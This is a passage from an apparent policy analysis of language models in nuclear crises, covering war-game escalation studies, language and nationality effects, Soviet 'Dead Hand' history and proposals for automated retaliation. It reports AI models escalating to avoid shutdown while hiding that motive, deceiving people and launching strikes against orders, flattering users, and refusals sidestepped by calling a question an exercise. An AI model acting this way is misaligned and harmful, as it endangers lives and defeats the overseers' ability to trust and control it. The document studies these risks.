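A small experiment by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory supports this explanation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries and let the AI players set their own aims. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The analysts ran each version only a few times and did not name the model. Their players also wrote their moves freely, while Payne's chose from a menu, so League and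 Dawson admit they don't know which difference between the two studies mattered.

An informal test from November supports the same conclusion. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) used a scoring system in which striking first always earned more points, whatever the other side did. A Mistral model destroyed its opponent even in a calm standoff with no threat, which was a good move under those rules but would be a poor choice for a real country.

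If the goal causes the escalation, models are less warlike than the headlines suggest, but not necessarily safe. Presidents and generals set goals, and "how do we win this war?" is a natural question in a crisis. A good human adviser would challenge the question if winning required a nuclear strike on a country that was already beaten. Four of Touchent's nine models never challenged it in English.

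A related objection is that the models treat the exercise as a game or a story, in which launching hurts nobody. Touchent chose the board-game format partly because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. The launch rates describe moves in a game, and a model might answer differently if it believed that lives were at stake. But military planners also use exercises and hypothetical cases. An officer whose question was refused could call it an exercise and get an answer, so the refusals aren't much of a safeguard.

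Human players escalate in war games too. League and Dawson point out that games give people a strong bias towards action, which real leaders may not share. A high rate of nuclear use in a simulation therefore doesn't show that a model is worse than a person in the same role.

More realistic material may also reduce escalation. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes giving a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises, then simulating a war over Taiwan and a wider war hundreds of times under varying conditions. Nuclear use tended to occur when a country was about to lose the regional war, and it usually stayed limited, though even limited use is hardly reassuring. Keay doesn't name the model or give figures, so the evidence is weak.

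The evidence partly supports the premise that models escalate too readily. Several models recommend nuclear use when told to win with no mention of the harm to people, but they rarely do so when asked more neutrally what a country should do. The evidence lacks a comparison with human experts answering the same nuclear questions.

### Wording, language and nationality

Touchent's main experiment varied the language. The table shows how often four of the nine models recommended a launch when Alpha was already winning and did not need one.

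| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Gemini's answers in French and Portuguese are more worrying than the restraint in Japanese that the paper's title highlights. Testing it only in English would have missed nearly half the danger. Claude Opus 4.6 was not completely stable either. When the two sides were level, it recommended a launch in 30% of Portuguese runs and no English ones. Each figure comes from 30 runs, so an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

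The language a model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the question. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the English prompt again and told it to write all its analysis in Japanese, it recommended a launch in 37% of runs. When told to write all its analysis in English, it recommended one in 93%. The rate for the English prompt had been 40% without any such instruction, so asking for written analysis in English more than doubled it. An officer might add that instruction in the hope of getting more careful advice.

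Models also give inconsistent answers. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same escalation question matched only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. That share was 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of this variation comes from deliberate randomness, which users can turn down. But consistent answers may still be bad. Gemini, the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

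Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. This is less clearly a fault, because a threat to survival is relevant to the decision. The country's name also had an effect. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of recommendations to North Korea and 10% of those to the United States. This too is less clearly a fault, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, and the models sometimes mentioned them, as when they cited China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

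Newer models have similar weaknesses. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, how willing they would be to start a full-scale war. The prompt did not mention nuclear weapons. Their average answer was 20.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, and it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with a sentence saying this was a test of alignment with human values. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models' answers without that sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 models' answers when it was included.

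Fitoussi found a larger and odder effect in Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the test, an enemy battery is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. The model chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the civilians on the other side were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. Playing the United States, it struck China in 10 of 12 runs. When only the names were swapped, it never struck the United States. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the pattern. One person ran the test and published it on a personal website, and it concerns a conventional strike, but the difference is too large to be chance.

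Users can also use this sensitivity to make models safer. Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera's study with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model with little safety training. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. In a separate test, asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

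That conclusion goes too far. The study covers one small model in one scenario, with ten runs for each change, and doesn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims. The countries still escalated somewhat by the last day. If fewer than 50 added words can cut escalation by more than half, a different 50 might increase it. Even if a ministry set its prompts in advance, a frightened official could type such words in a crisis.

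The evidence supports the premise about wording and language more clearly than the other four. That premise holds for many models, including some from the second half of 2026, though to very different degrees.

### Errors that look like good advice

A bad nuclear recommendation is hard to recognise, even with plenty of time, because there is no correct answer to check it against. The model's explanation may not help. In Fitoussi's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never gave the enemy's nationality as a reason. When it played the United States, it argued that the strike was proportionate because the deaths were equal on both sides. When it played China, it argued that the same equality made the strike hard to justify. Either argument sounds reasonable by itself. Fitoussi found the problem only by swapping the names and running the scenario many times, which a president's staff could not do during an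 emergency conference.

A model's intermediate reasoning, which it writes before its answer, can reveal more than the answer does. Fitoussi told models managing a crisis for a government that choosing de-escalation would get them shut down. A Grok model escalated in 299 of 300 runs. It publicly justified this as a way to avoid uncontrolled escalation by humans, but its own survival came up in its intermediate reasoning in 93% of cases. An overseer who read that reasoning could have caught the motive, but most officials who receive a summary or recommendation would never see the reasoning.

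Touchent's results also suggest that the reasoning gives some information about the recommendation. In the already-won scenario in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. This pattern helps a researcher who has hundreds of transcripts to compare, but an officer could not use it to tell whether one particular recommendation was sound.

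Wrong forecasts can also contain good analysis. In one of Payne's games, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike, but predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make a threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, and the simulated accident turned this into all-out war. A reader might well have trusted Gemini's forecast more because of the analysis that came with it.

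Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, lists "decision laundering" among five ways language models can fail in war games. The phrase suggests that a model's choice could pass for the considered judgement of the people who ran the exercise. Matlin argues that war games using these models should not inform planning, doctrine or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that the system is safe for that use.

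The evidence that errors are hard to detect is fairly convincing for recommendations and forecasts, but much weaker for translations and many factual summaries, which an officer with enough time can compare with the originals. None of these studies measured how many mistakes officers noticed.

### The lack of real cases

Nuclear weapons have been used in war only in 1945, against a country that had none. Because no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, developers cannot train or test a model on examples of leaders following nuclear advice in one and finding out whether it was right.

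Models learn instead from what people have written. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that this material contains much more about threats, resolve and coercion than about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they mostly keep their doubts secret. A model may therefore learn from their threats without learning about their doubts. This is a plausible explanation for escalation, but Panda and Reddie don't test it, and League and Dawson suspect that models escalate because of how the games are designed.

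Historical crises can fill only part of the gap. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic war games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was apparently repeating history from its training data instead of responding to the situation. A model that gave sensible advice about the Cuban Missile Crisis might be doing the same, and its advice about a new crisis could be worse. League and Dawson suggest comparing models with human players and with mathematically optimal play in simple games, though they accept that neither would fully solve the problem.

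The premise is correct for advice about whether to use nuclear weapons, and better AI won't provide the wars needed to test that advice. But it applies equally to human advisers, who have never advised on such a war either. It doesn't apply to tasks such as translation, where a ministry could test a model on thousands of real military messages with known meanings.

### Whether better models will fix the problem

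Some evidence suggests that more capable models aren't necessarily more careful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. In simulations, some models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and even launched nuclear strikes against orders. Stronger reasoning did not reduce these risks. But those models are all old now, and the finding does not rule out improvement through other kinds of training.

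Models of similar age differ widely, which suggests that training choices matter. In another of Fitoussi's tests, Claude and GPT models refused every conventional strike that would kill three or more enemy civilians for each citizen saved. A Grok model struck in 41% of runs when the ratio was 30 to 1. The nationality effect in Claude Sonnet 5.5 was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and absent from Opus 5.5. If one model has a fault that a closely related model lacks, developers can probably remove that fault once someone has noticed it.

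Nobody seems to have run the same nuclear test on several generations of one model, which would be the obvious way to measure progress. Comparing Rivera's results with Payne's wouldn't measure it, because the rules, goals and scoring all differ. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) publicly presented the nuclear benchmark on 3 December, but the models it covers predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Jensen and colleagues have released the scenarios, so other researchers could soon test newer models. But future models may have seen those scenarios in training, so researchers will need to keep some new scenarios private.

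It is therefore unclear whether the faults will fade, and some may fade while others persist. Developers could plausibly make advice more consistent across languages, because they can measure the inconsistency. They will find it harder to show that consistent advice is also good. The failures of GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4 are not enough to justify a permanent ban.

### Whether the faults are unique to language models

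Human advisers share most of these weaknesses to some extent. They have no experience of nuclear war, they can be too aggressive, and they give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. The surveys in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* showed that the way options are presented affects people too. Nobody has yet tested how consistent human advisers are by asking them the same nuclear question five times or in four languages.

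Language models do differ from people in that they are more likely to share the same errors. Ten experienced advisers with different careers and prejudices have some chance of correcting each other, whereas ten copies of one model all have the same biases. League and Dawson note that running a model a thousand times gives a very precise measurement of its bias but doesn't show that it is a bias. Using different models would help, but Touchent found four models from four companies that all recommended the same unnecessary launch.

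Payne also raises the possibility that models lack fear. The reluctance to use nuclear weapons may rest partly on dread, which probably influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, whereas a model can discuss a nuclear strike as one more move. Payne recognises that this is speculative. Human restraint has lasted only about 80 years and might also fail under enough pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, so fear can't be the only possible source of restraint.

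Research linked automation to nuclear escalation before today's language models existed. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, cites a 2021 study that found war games with heavy computer automation more likely to end in nuclear use. But older software with fixed rules would not recommend a different strike because someone asked in French. It also could not answer a president's open-ended question, so officials would be less likely to rely on it for advice.

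The evidence doesn't establish that language models are uniquely unfit. Lamparth's comparison suggests that older models could be more aggressive than experts, but no published test compares current models with human advisers on nuclear decisions. Models are less predictable than rule-based software, and copies of one model are less independent than a group of people. Those are good reasons to keep current models from recommending or ranking nuclear options until someone has compared them with human advisers, but not to stop a linguist from using one to translate a message and then checking the translation.

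## Could language models make nuclear war less likely?

A language model might help prevent a nuclear strike even if nobody should trust it to recommend one. It might find an innocent explanation for a warning, or help a diplomat understand a rival's message correctly. A norm that kept language models out of all nuclear work would give up these benefits, so it matters how much models would actually help.

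Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and strengthening second-strike forces, the weapons able to survive an attack and hit back. A leader with good warning and safe weapons has less reason to hurry. But most of that benefit would come from sensors and communications, where language models have little to offer. In their 2026 reassessment, Scharre and Depp described nuclear uses of AI as a low priority for the Pentagon, so there is still little experience to test the argument against. They saw "modest progress" in diplomacy and called China's 2024 commitment to human control a valuable first step.

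*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) finds logical arguments on both sides of the wider debate, but no empirical evidence to decide between them. France, Britain and the United States complained that UN resolution 80/23 neglected AI's potential benefits, but they didn't name any.

### More time for the leader

Horowitz argues that software that recognises a launch sooner could restore some of the decision time lost to faster missiles. The leader could then think carefully instead of acting on a first impression, and there would be more time to discover a false alarm. A language model might save more time by summarising reports and drafting options. General Cotton wanted AI to help him bring the president new options in minutes instead of hours. Trevithick reports that Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the US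 bombers and land-based missiles, said speed was "probably the most critical thing".

Whether this helps depends on what sets the deadline. If missiles are on their way, their flight time sets it, and each minute saved on a summary gives the president another minute to decide, minus the time spent checking the summary. A slower crisis may have no fixed deadline. A president who has to wait two hours for a new strike option may calm down or learn that the first reports were wrong. If the option arrives in two minutes, the president can order the strike before either happens. A minimum waiting period for strikes when no attack is incoming would prevent this, but neither general proposed one in these remarks.

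No published experiment seems to show that leaders use the time AI saves them to think, and military officers tend to describe speed as a way to get ahead of an opponent. Cotton wanted "faster and better decisions" to keep an advantage over adversaries, and his successor, Admiral Correll, wants AI for "decision and warfighting advantage", according to GovCIO Media. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* warns that rapid AI output could leave less room for deliberation and diplomacy.

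A rival may also react badly to a faster opponent. Shanahan thinks that just the perception that a state is adding AI to nuclear command could be destabilising. Cotton said nearly the opposite, that technological superiority strengthens deterrence by making adversaries uncertain. That may be true in peacetime, but in a crisis, a rival who doesn't know how quickly the United States can decide might feel pressure to move first.

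Researchers could test both effects with crisis games. For *Algorithmic Stability*, the think tank CSIS ran randomised games in 2023 that varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The players had at least ten years' national-security experience. A new version could also give some players faster summaries and measure how long they deliberated.

### Searching for innocent explanations

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Stanford researcher Herbert Lin suggests that AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster. But he also thinks that an AI system limited to sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack. The test data that triggered the alarm contained everything a real attack would have produced, so a person or machine needed other information to recognize the error.

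In principle, a language model could help check whether a warning of attack is false by searching exercise schedules, maintenance logs and notices of missile tests much faster than an officer could. This is conjecture, and some of the work doesn't need a language model. In 1979 an ordinary program might have caught the error by comparing the supposed attack with a library of stored test scenarios.

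The closest experimental evidence is discouraging. Horowitz describes research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The people with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to flag and followed its advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Officers could make the same mistake with a model that searches for innocent explanations. If it found none, they might treat that as confirmation of an attack and stop looking.

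A fluent model can probably also produce an innocent explanation for a real attack, which could lead officials to dismiss it. Waiting because of such a mistake is less dangerous for a country whose submarines can retaliate later than for one that fears losing all its weapons at once. The countries under most pressure to launch quickly would therefore find it hardest to wait when a model's output casts doubt on a warning.

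Depp and Scharre offer a more modest improvement. If software detects signs that a crew is fuelling a missile, it should report "fueling" and not "preparing to launch", which is a conclusion that may be wrong. Reporting only the observation might lead an analyst to ask for more information. A language model makes this harder because it can turn the observation into the conclusion while summarising.

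Shanahan judged in September 2025 that language models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Newer models are more capable, so this judgement should be tested again, but greater capability alone doesn't show that they have overcome these problems.

### Arguing against the staff

The president's staff could also use a model to generate arguments against the interpretation most of them favour. These might include objections that a junior officer would keep quiet about for fear of harming their career. Leo Keay, who studies American nuclear strategy, makes a related point in an article for RUSI, a British defence institute, saying that simulations can expose planners' assumptions before a crisis does. No published study seems to have tested whether using a model to challenge the staff's view improves nuclear assessments.

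A language model's objections are useful only if they are more frequent when the staff are wrong. Suppose the staff are wrong in 10 of every 100 assessments, and the model flags 80% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones. It would then raise 35 objections, only 8 of them justified. An objection would therefore raise the chance that the staff are wrong from 10% to about 23%. That is well worth a second look when there are two weeks to decide. But in a six-minute conference, officers who had seen three out of four objections turn out to be wrong would probably ignore the next one.

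Training or instructions could also stop a model from raising objections. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model may learn to agree without anyone intending it. An official could also deliberately make it agree by rewriting its instructions. The president might then be told that even the AI agreed. As a safeguard, an office outside the chain of command could control the instructions and record every objection.

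### Forecasting an adversary's reply

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, makes the most direct argument for using language models in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), first published by RealClearDefense, he accepts that humans must choose the targets and decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But he wants the Pentagon to use AI, including language models, to estimate how an adversary would respond to American strikes.

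In his example, the United States considers destroying a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. A model that had information on China's leaders, aims and forces might give these chances:

| China's response | Chance |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| Nothing | 20% |
| A nuclear strike on the US base in Guam | 10% |
| A nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

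Peters made up these figures to illustrate the idea. Such a forecast could prevent a nuclear war if planners decided that a 12% chance of a nuclear response was too high. He would also let commanders use the model after a Chinese nuclear attack, to estimate which retaliatory strike would most likely end the war and which would most likely provoke an all-out response. The model would be "a single input" among others.

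Peters cites no evidence that models can make such forecasts accurately. AI systems now forecast many public events about as well as skilled people, which makes the idea more plausible than it was a few years ago. But forecasters of elections or prices can learn from thousands of past cases, and they usually find out within months whether they were right. The United States and China have never fought a war as nuclear powers. If a model estimated a 2% chance of a strike on Hawaii, testers would need about 30 comparable wars without such a strike to rule out a true chance of 10% with 95% confidence.

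Nuclear crises differ in other ways too. The forecast is about what would happen if the United States attacked, so if the president decides not to attack because of it, nobody learns whether it was right. The outcome also depends on what a few Chinese leaders privately think, and they might change their minds if they suspected that American planners were relying on a model of them.

Peters concludes that if AI can predict an adversary's behaviour better than humans can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That is reasonable, but nobody has shown that AI can do this. Human planners can't prove their own forecasts of nuclear war either, so a model might still help by listing reactions they had overlooked. It would be safer to list these without percentages, which look more precise than anyone can justify. The case for using a model after nuclear war has begun is weaker still, because Panda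 and Reddie suspect that models learn far less about ending such a war than about making threats.

### Exploring escalation in peacetime

Keay thinks researchers should use models in peacetime to map many ways a war could escalate, not to predict what will happen. He argues that refusing to do this would also be risky, because nuclear strategy rests on a few historical crises, some theory and a limited number of war games. In his simulated wars over Taiwan and across several regions, decisive victories were rare, and most wars ended in stalemate, a pause, or bargaining after severe damage. A leader who expected a limited nuclear strike to win a war cleanly might reconsider after seeing these results.

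Keay reports that human exercises led him to similar conclusions about when a country would use nuclear weapons first. This agreement provides less support than it seems to, because he had given the model lessons from human exercises before running the simulations. Hundreds of runs can show what follows from a model's assumptions, but they don't add new facts about how leaders behave.

The results could also make nuclear war more likely if planners trusted them too much. In Keay's simulations, nuclear use often stayed limited. He calls this dangerous and fragile, but a less careful reader might conclude that a small nuclear war would be manageable. If the simulations are run in peacetime, critics have months to find such mistakes, change the assumptions and run them again.

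### Messages between adversaries

A language model could translate a message from a rival government within seconds, point out ambiguous phrases, and suggest a less threatening reply. The Rome Declaration calls for crisis communications and longer decision times, according to the European Leadership Network, but that does not imply support for having a model write the messages. The case for using models this way rests on their general skill with language, and no published test seems to have measured whether rivals in a simulated nuclear crisis understand each other better with a model's help.

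Diplomats sometimes choose a vague phrase deliberately, and a model that makes it clearer in translation changes the message. A rival who suspected that a model had drafted a leader's apology might doubt that the leader meant it. Shanahan raises the more serious danger that adversaries could use AI to fake audio or video of leaders making statements in a crisis. If that became common, governments would have more reason to distrust genuine messages.

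Translation is easier to make safe than drafting. The sender can attach the original text, and the receiving government can have its own linguists check the sentences that matter most. A draft needs review by an official who knows what the leader wants to offer, and that official would probably have to rewrite much of it anyway.

### Checking arms agreements

Shanahan lists monitoring and verifying arms control among AI's possible stabilising effects. In *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, Alvira (2026) suggests that governments start with technical uses of AI, such as helping the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Governments might cooperate on that even while they resist discussing AI in nuclear command.

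A language model could compare a government's declarations with trade records, inspection reports and scientific papers in many languages, and flag contradictions for inspectors. How well this would work is unclear, but it is much easier to test than a crisis forecast, because inspectors could try it on old cases where they know the answer. They would also usually have time to investigate a contradiction before accusing anyone.

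The likely benefit is smaller than it would have been a few years ago. New START has expired, so American and Russian inspectors no longer have its limits on long-range weapons to verify. The 2026 NPT conference, where Alvira hoped governments would begin technical discussions of AI, ended without an agreed document. AI would also be little help in checking promises about AI because, as Lin points out, a government could easily disguise what its code is for.

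### Which uses fit the norm

Lin offers six conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky:

- Mistakes would do little harm.
- Companies already use something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- Testers can compare the output with a known right answer.
- The rest of the system works without the AI.
- Something else can limit the damage if the AI fails.

Lin doesn't think these can be combined into a single score, but a use that meets more of them is generally safer. Maintenance forecasts meet most of them, as does another of Lin's suggestions, software that continuously checks records on people with access to nuclear weapons and flags possible problems for a human to review. Estimating an adversary's intentions in a crisis meets very few.

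The table sorts the uses by what the official promises would allow. "Restricted" means that the wide reading requires a human to control that step but does not ban the model.

| Use | Position under the norm | Evidence that it would reduce nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking arms agreements | Compatible with every version | Plausible and testable |
| Exploring escalation in peacetime research | Compatible with every version, if planners don't put the results straight into war plans | Some simulations, no measured benefit |
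| Maintenance forecasts and staff screening, with human review | Compatible with every version | Plausible, with a small effect on the risk of war |
| Condensing reports and drafting options for the president | Restricted by the wide reading | None on how leaders use the time saved |
| Searching for innocent explanations of a warning | Restricted by the wide reading | Conjecture, with discouraging results from a related experiment |
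| Arguing against the staff's assessment | Restricted by the wide reading | Conjecture |
| Forecasting an adversary's reply or comparing strike options | Restricted by the wide reading | None from nuclear crises |
| Translating or drafting crisis messages | Restricted by the wide reading if they could affect the decision on nuclear use | Conjecture |
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons, or launching them without human approval | No government defends it | None |

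Automated threats to retaliate complicate the last row, but Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision.

Nearly all the uses that could stop a war during a crisis are in the restricted group, where the evidence is weakest. A government that wanted to try using a model to search for innocent explanations of an apparent attack could start in exercises. It could tell officers to check again if the model finds an explanation, but never to treat its failure to find one as confirmation of an attack.

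## Automated retaliation and the incentive to delegate

No government defends letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, but a norm against it matters only if someone might be tempted. One plausible motive is to guarantee retaliation. If an enemy's first strike kills the leader and cuts the communication lines, a machine could still order the launch, so the enemy gains less by targeting the leadership. The other is to make a threat believable. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a small piece of territory may well be bluffing, because carrying out the threat could be suicidal. If a machine controls the launch, the leader may no longer be able to back down.

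### How the Soviet system worked

The Soviet Union came closest to building a machine for automated retaliation. Many writers call it "Dead Hand" or "Perimeter", but Podvig (2026) explains in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that Perimeter is only one of several ways to deliver the launch order within a larger command system. Because Soviet plans relied on retaliating after an attack, someone who could give the order had to survive, and the order had to reach the remaining missiles.

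Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, sets out the sequence:

1. In peacetime, the launch equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order.
2. If the early-warning system reports an attack, the leaders confer and can send a "preliminary command". This connects the channels that would carry a launch order and authorises at least one reserve command post to act if it loses the leadership. It launches nothing, so leaders might send it fairly readily.
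3. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the leaders are still alive, they decide whether to retaliate, and they can choose not to.
4. If the reserve post detects explosions and establishes that the leadership and the central command post are gone, it can issue the launch order itself.
5. The order goes out through several channels, including Perimeter's command rockets. These fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order for 20 to 50 minutes, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews.

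The last step is automatic, but it comes after the launch order. Experts disagree about whether the human crew in the reserve post has a real choice at the fourth step.

### What the crew could decide

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter. He wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". A West Hawaii Today (2012) column about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system, calls it "partially automatic" and says it went on combat duty in 1985. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom the crew would have had. This matters because the crew could refuse to launch only if they had launch authority and were not just following mechanical procedures.

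In a test on 13 November 1984, according to Blair, a radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a communications rocket. The rocket relayed the order in flight to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched towards Kamchatka. The test showed that the order could travel automatically, but not whether the crew at the radio station could have stopped it.

Soviet designers considered removing the crew's choice. In their original plan, once leaders had activated the system, the command rockets would launch unless someone sent a stop order within a set time. The planners rejected this because they might not have been able to stop the process. Under a proposal from the 1980s, the Soviet Union would have switched the system to automatic only during a crisis and told the adversary about it. That would have served both motives by guaranteeing retaliation and advertising it. According to Podvig, the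 idea lacked support among the leadership and the system never operated this way.

### Whether Russia has revived it

In September 2026, several news reports said that Russia had reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to show that the Russian military had greatly expanded Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. Between 2018 and 2024, the military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. A Russian colonel wrote that the bunker went on combat duty in 2023, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026).

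Podvig accepts that Russia upgraded the bunker but says, probably correctly, that the system had never been switched off. A 2025 table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists a regiment with three launchers for Sirena-M command missiles as active, so the system's missiles are still in service as well as the bunker.

It is less clear how automatic the system is now. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who took part in the upgrade, wrote that it can work in both "automated" and "automatic" mode, and the second apparently needs no operator. Podvig replies that this option also existed in the 1980s. That seems to conflict with the chapter in his book, which concludes that the Soviet Union never deployed Perimeter in a form that could launch the command rockets automatically. Perhaps the reserve post had the equipment for automatic operation but nobody used it. No public evidence shows which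 mode Russia uses today.

Podvig doubts that the mode matters much, because an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does little more than a wire connected to the same light would. The officer would have formal but not effective control. But another of Podvig's examples suggests that people can make a difference. When the command centre of the Soviet missile forces once sent a preliminary command by mistake, only one missile division raised its readiness, because the others recognised the error. An officer sealed in a mountain, with instruments registering explosions and no answer from Moscow, would have fewer grounds for doubt. Even so, he could try another radio or wait an hour, which an automatic trigger would do only if its designers had thought of it.

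### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. They worried that the president could have too little time to assess an attack and send an order, because stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect and a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Under their proposal, the president would approve responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out.

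They also described three alternatives:

- building forces that could better survive a first strike
- attacking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike
- placing missiles close to adversaries, so that they faced the same time pressure and might negotiate

Lowther and McGiffin were fairly tentative. They admitted that AI often fails and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by repeated practice, the way a program can learn Go. They also said they were not mainly concerned with which option the United States chose.

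The replies were hostile. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarised the proposal as giving AI control over "the launch button". This is blunt but mostly fair, since no person would act between detection and response. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

The proposed system's trigger is more dangerous than the Soviet system's. The Soviet reserve post had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before it could act, and those are very hard to mistake for anything else. A system meant to respond within six minutes would have to rely on early warning, and might have started a nuclear war during the false alarm of November 1979.

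The United States has other ways to guarantee retaliation. Its submarines can survive a surprise attack, but someone still has to order them to fire. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such delegation is a human version of the dead hand. An officer might use the authority wrongly, but nobody has to trust a machine's assessment. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting to absorb a first strike means accepting many American deaths. An automated response wouldn't stop missiles already in flight, so it would save those people only if it deterred the attack.

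### Experiments on automated threats

The second motive comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), the published version of *Out of the Loop Again*, argues that automating a nuclear launch could work in the same way. A computer's launch decision does not depend on the harm a nuclear war would do unless someone programs the computer to take that harm into account.

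They tested this with two samples of the British public and one of members of Parliament (MPs). Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. The table shows how the answers changed when the threat was automated.

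| Measure | 800 adults, 2023 | About 1,060 adults, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for NATO attacking | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated risk of a mistaken Russian launch even if NATO held back | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

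In the first survey, the share of respondents strongly opposed to attacking rose from 10.9% to 20%. The second survey was a harder test because Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Automation did not significantly increase public support for military spending or for keeping British nuclear weapons, so the threat had fewer drawbacks for Russia than they had predicted.

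The MPs' answers are puzzling because they became less willing to attack even though they did not think a nuclear response was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that an automated threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. Each MP also read both versions, while members of the public read only one. Seeing both may have led some MPs to answer the two differently because they thought they were supposed to.

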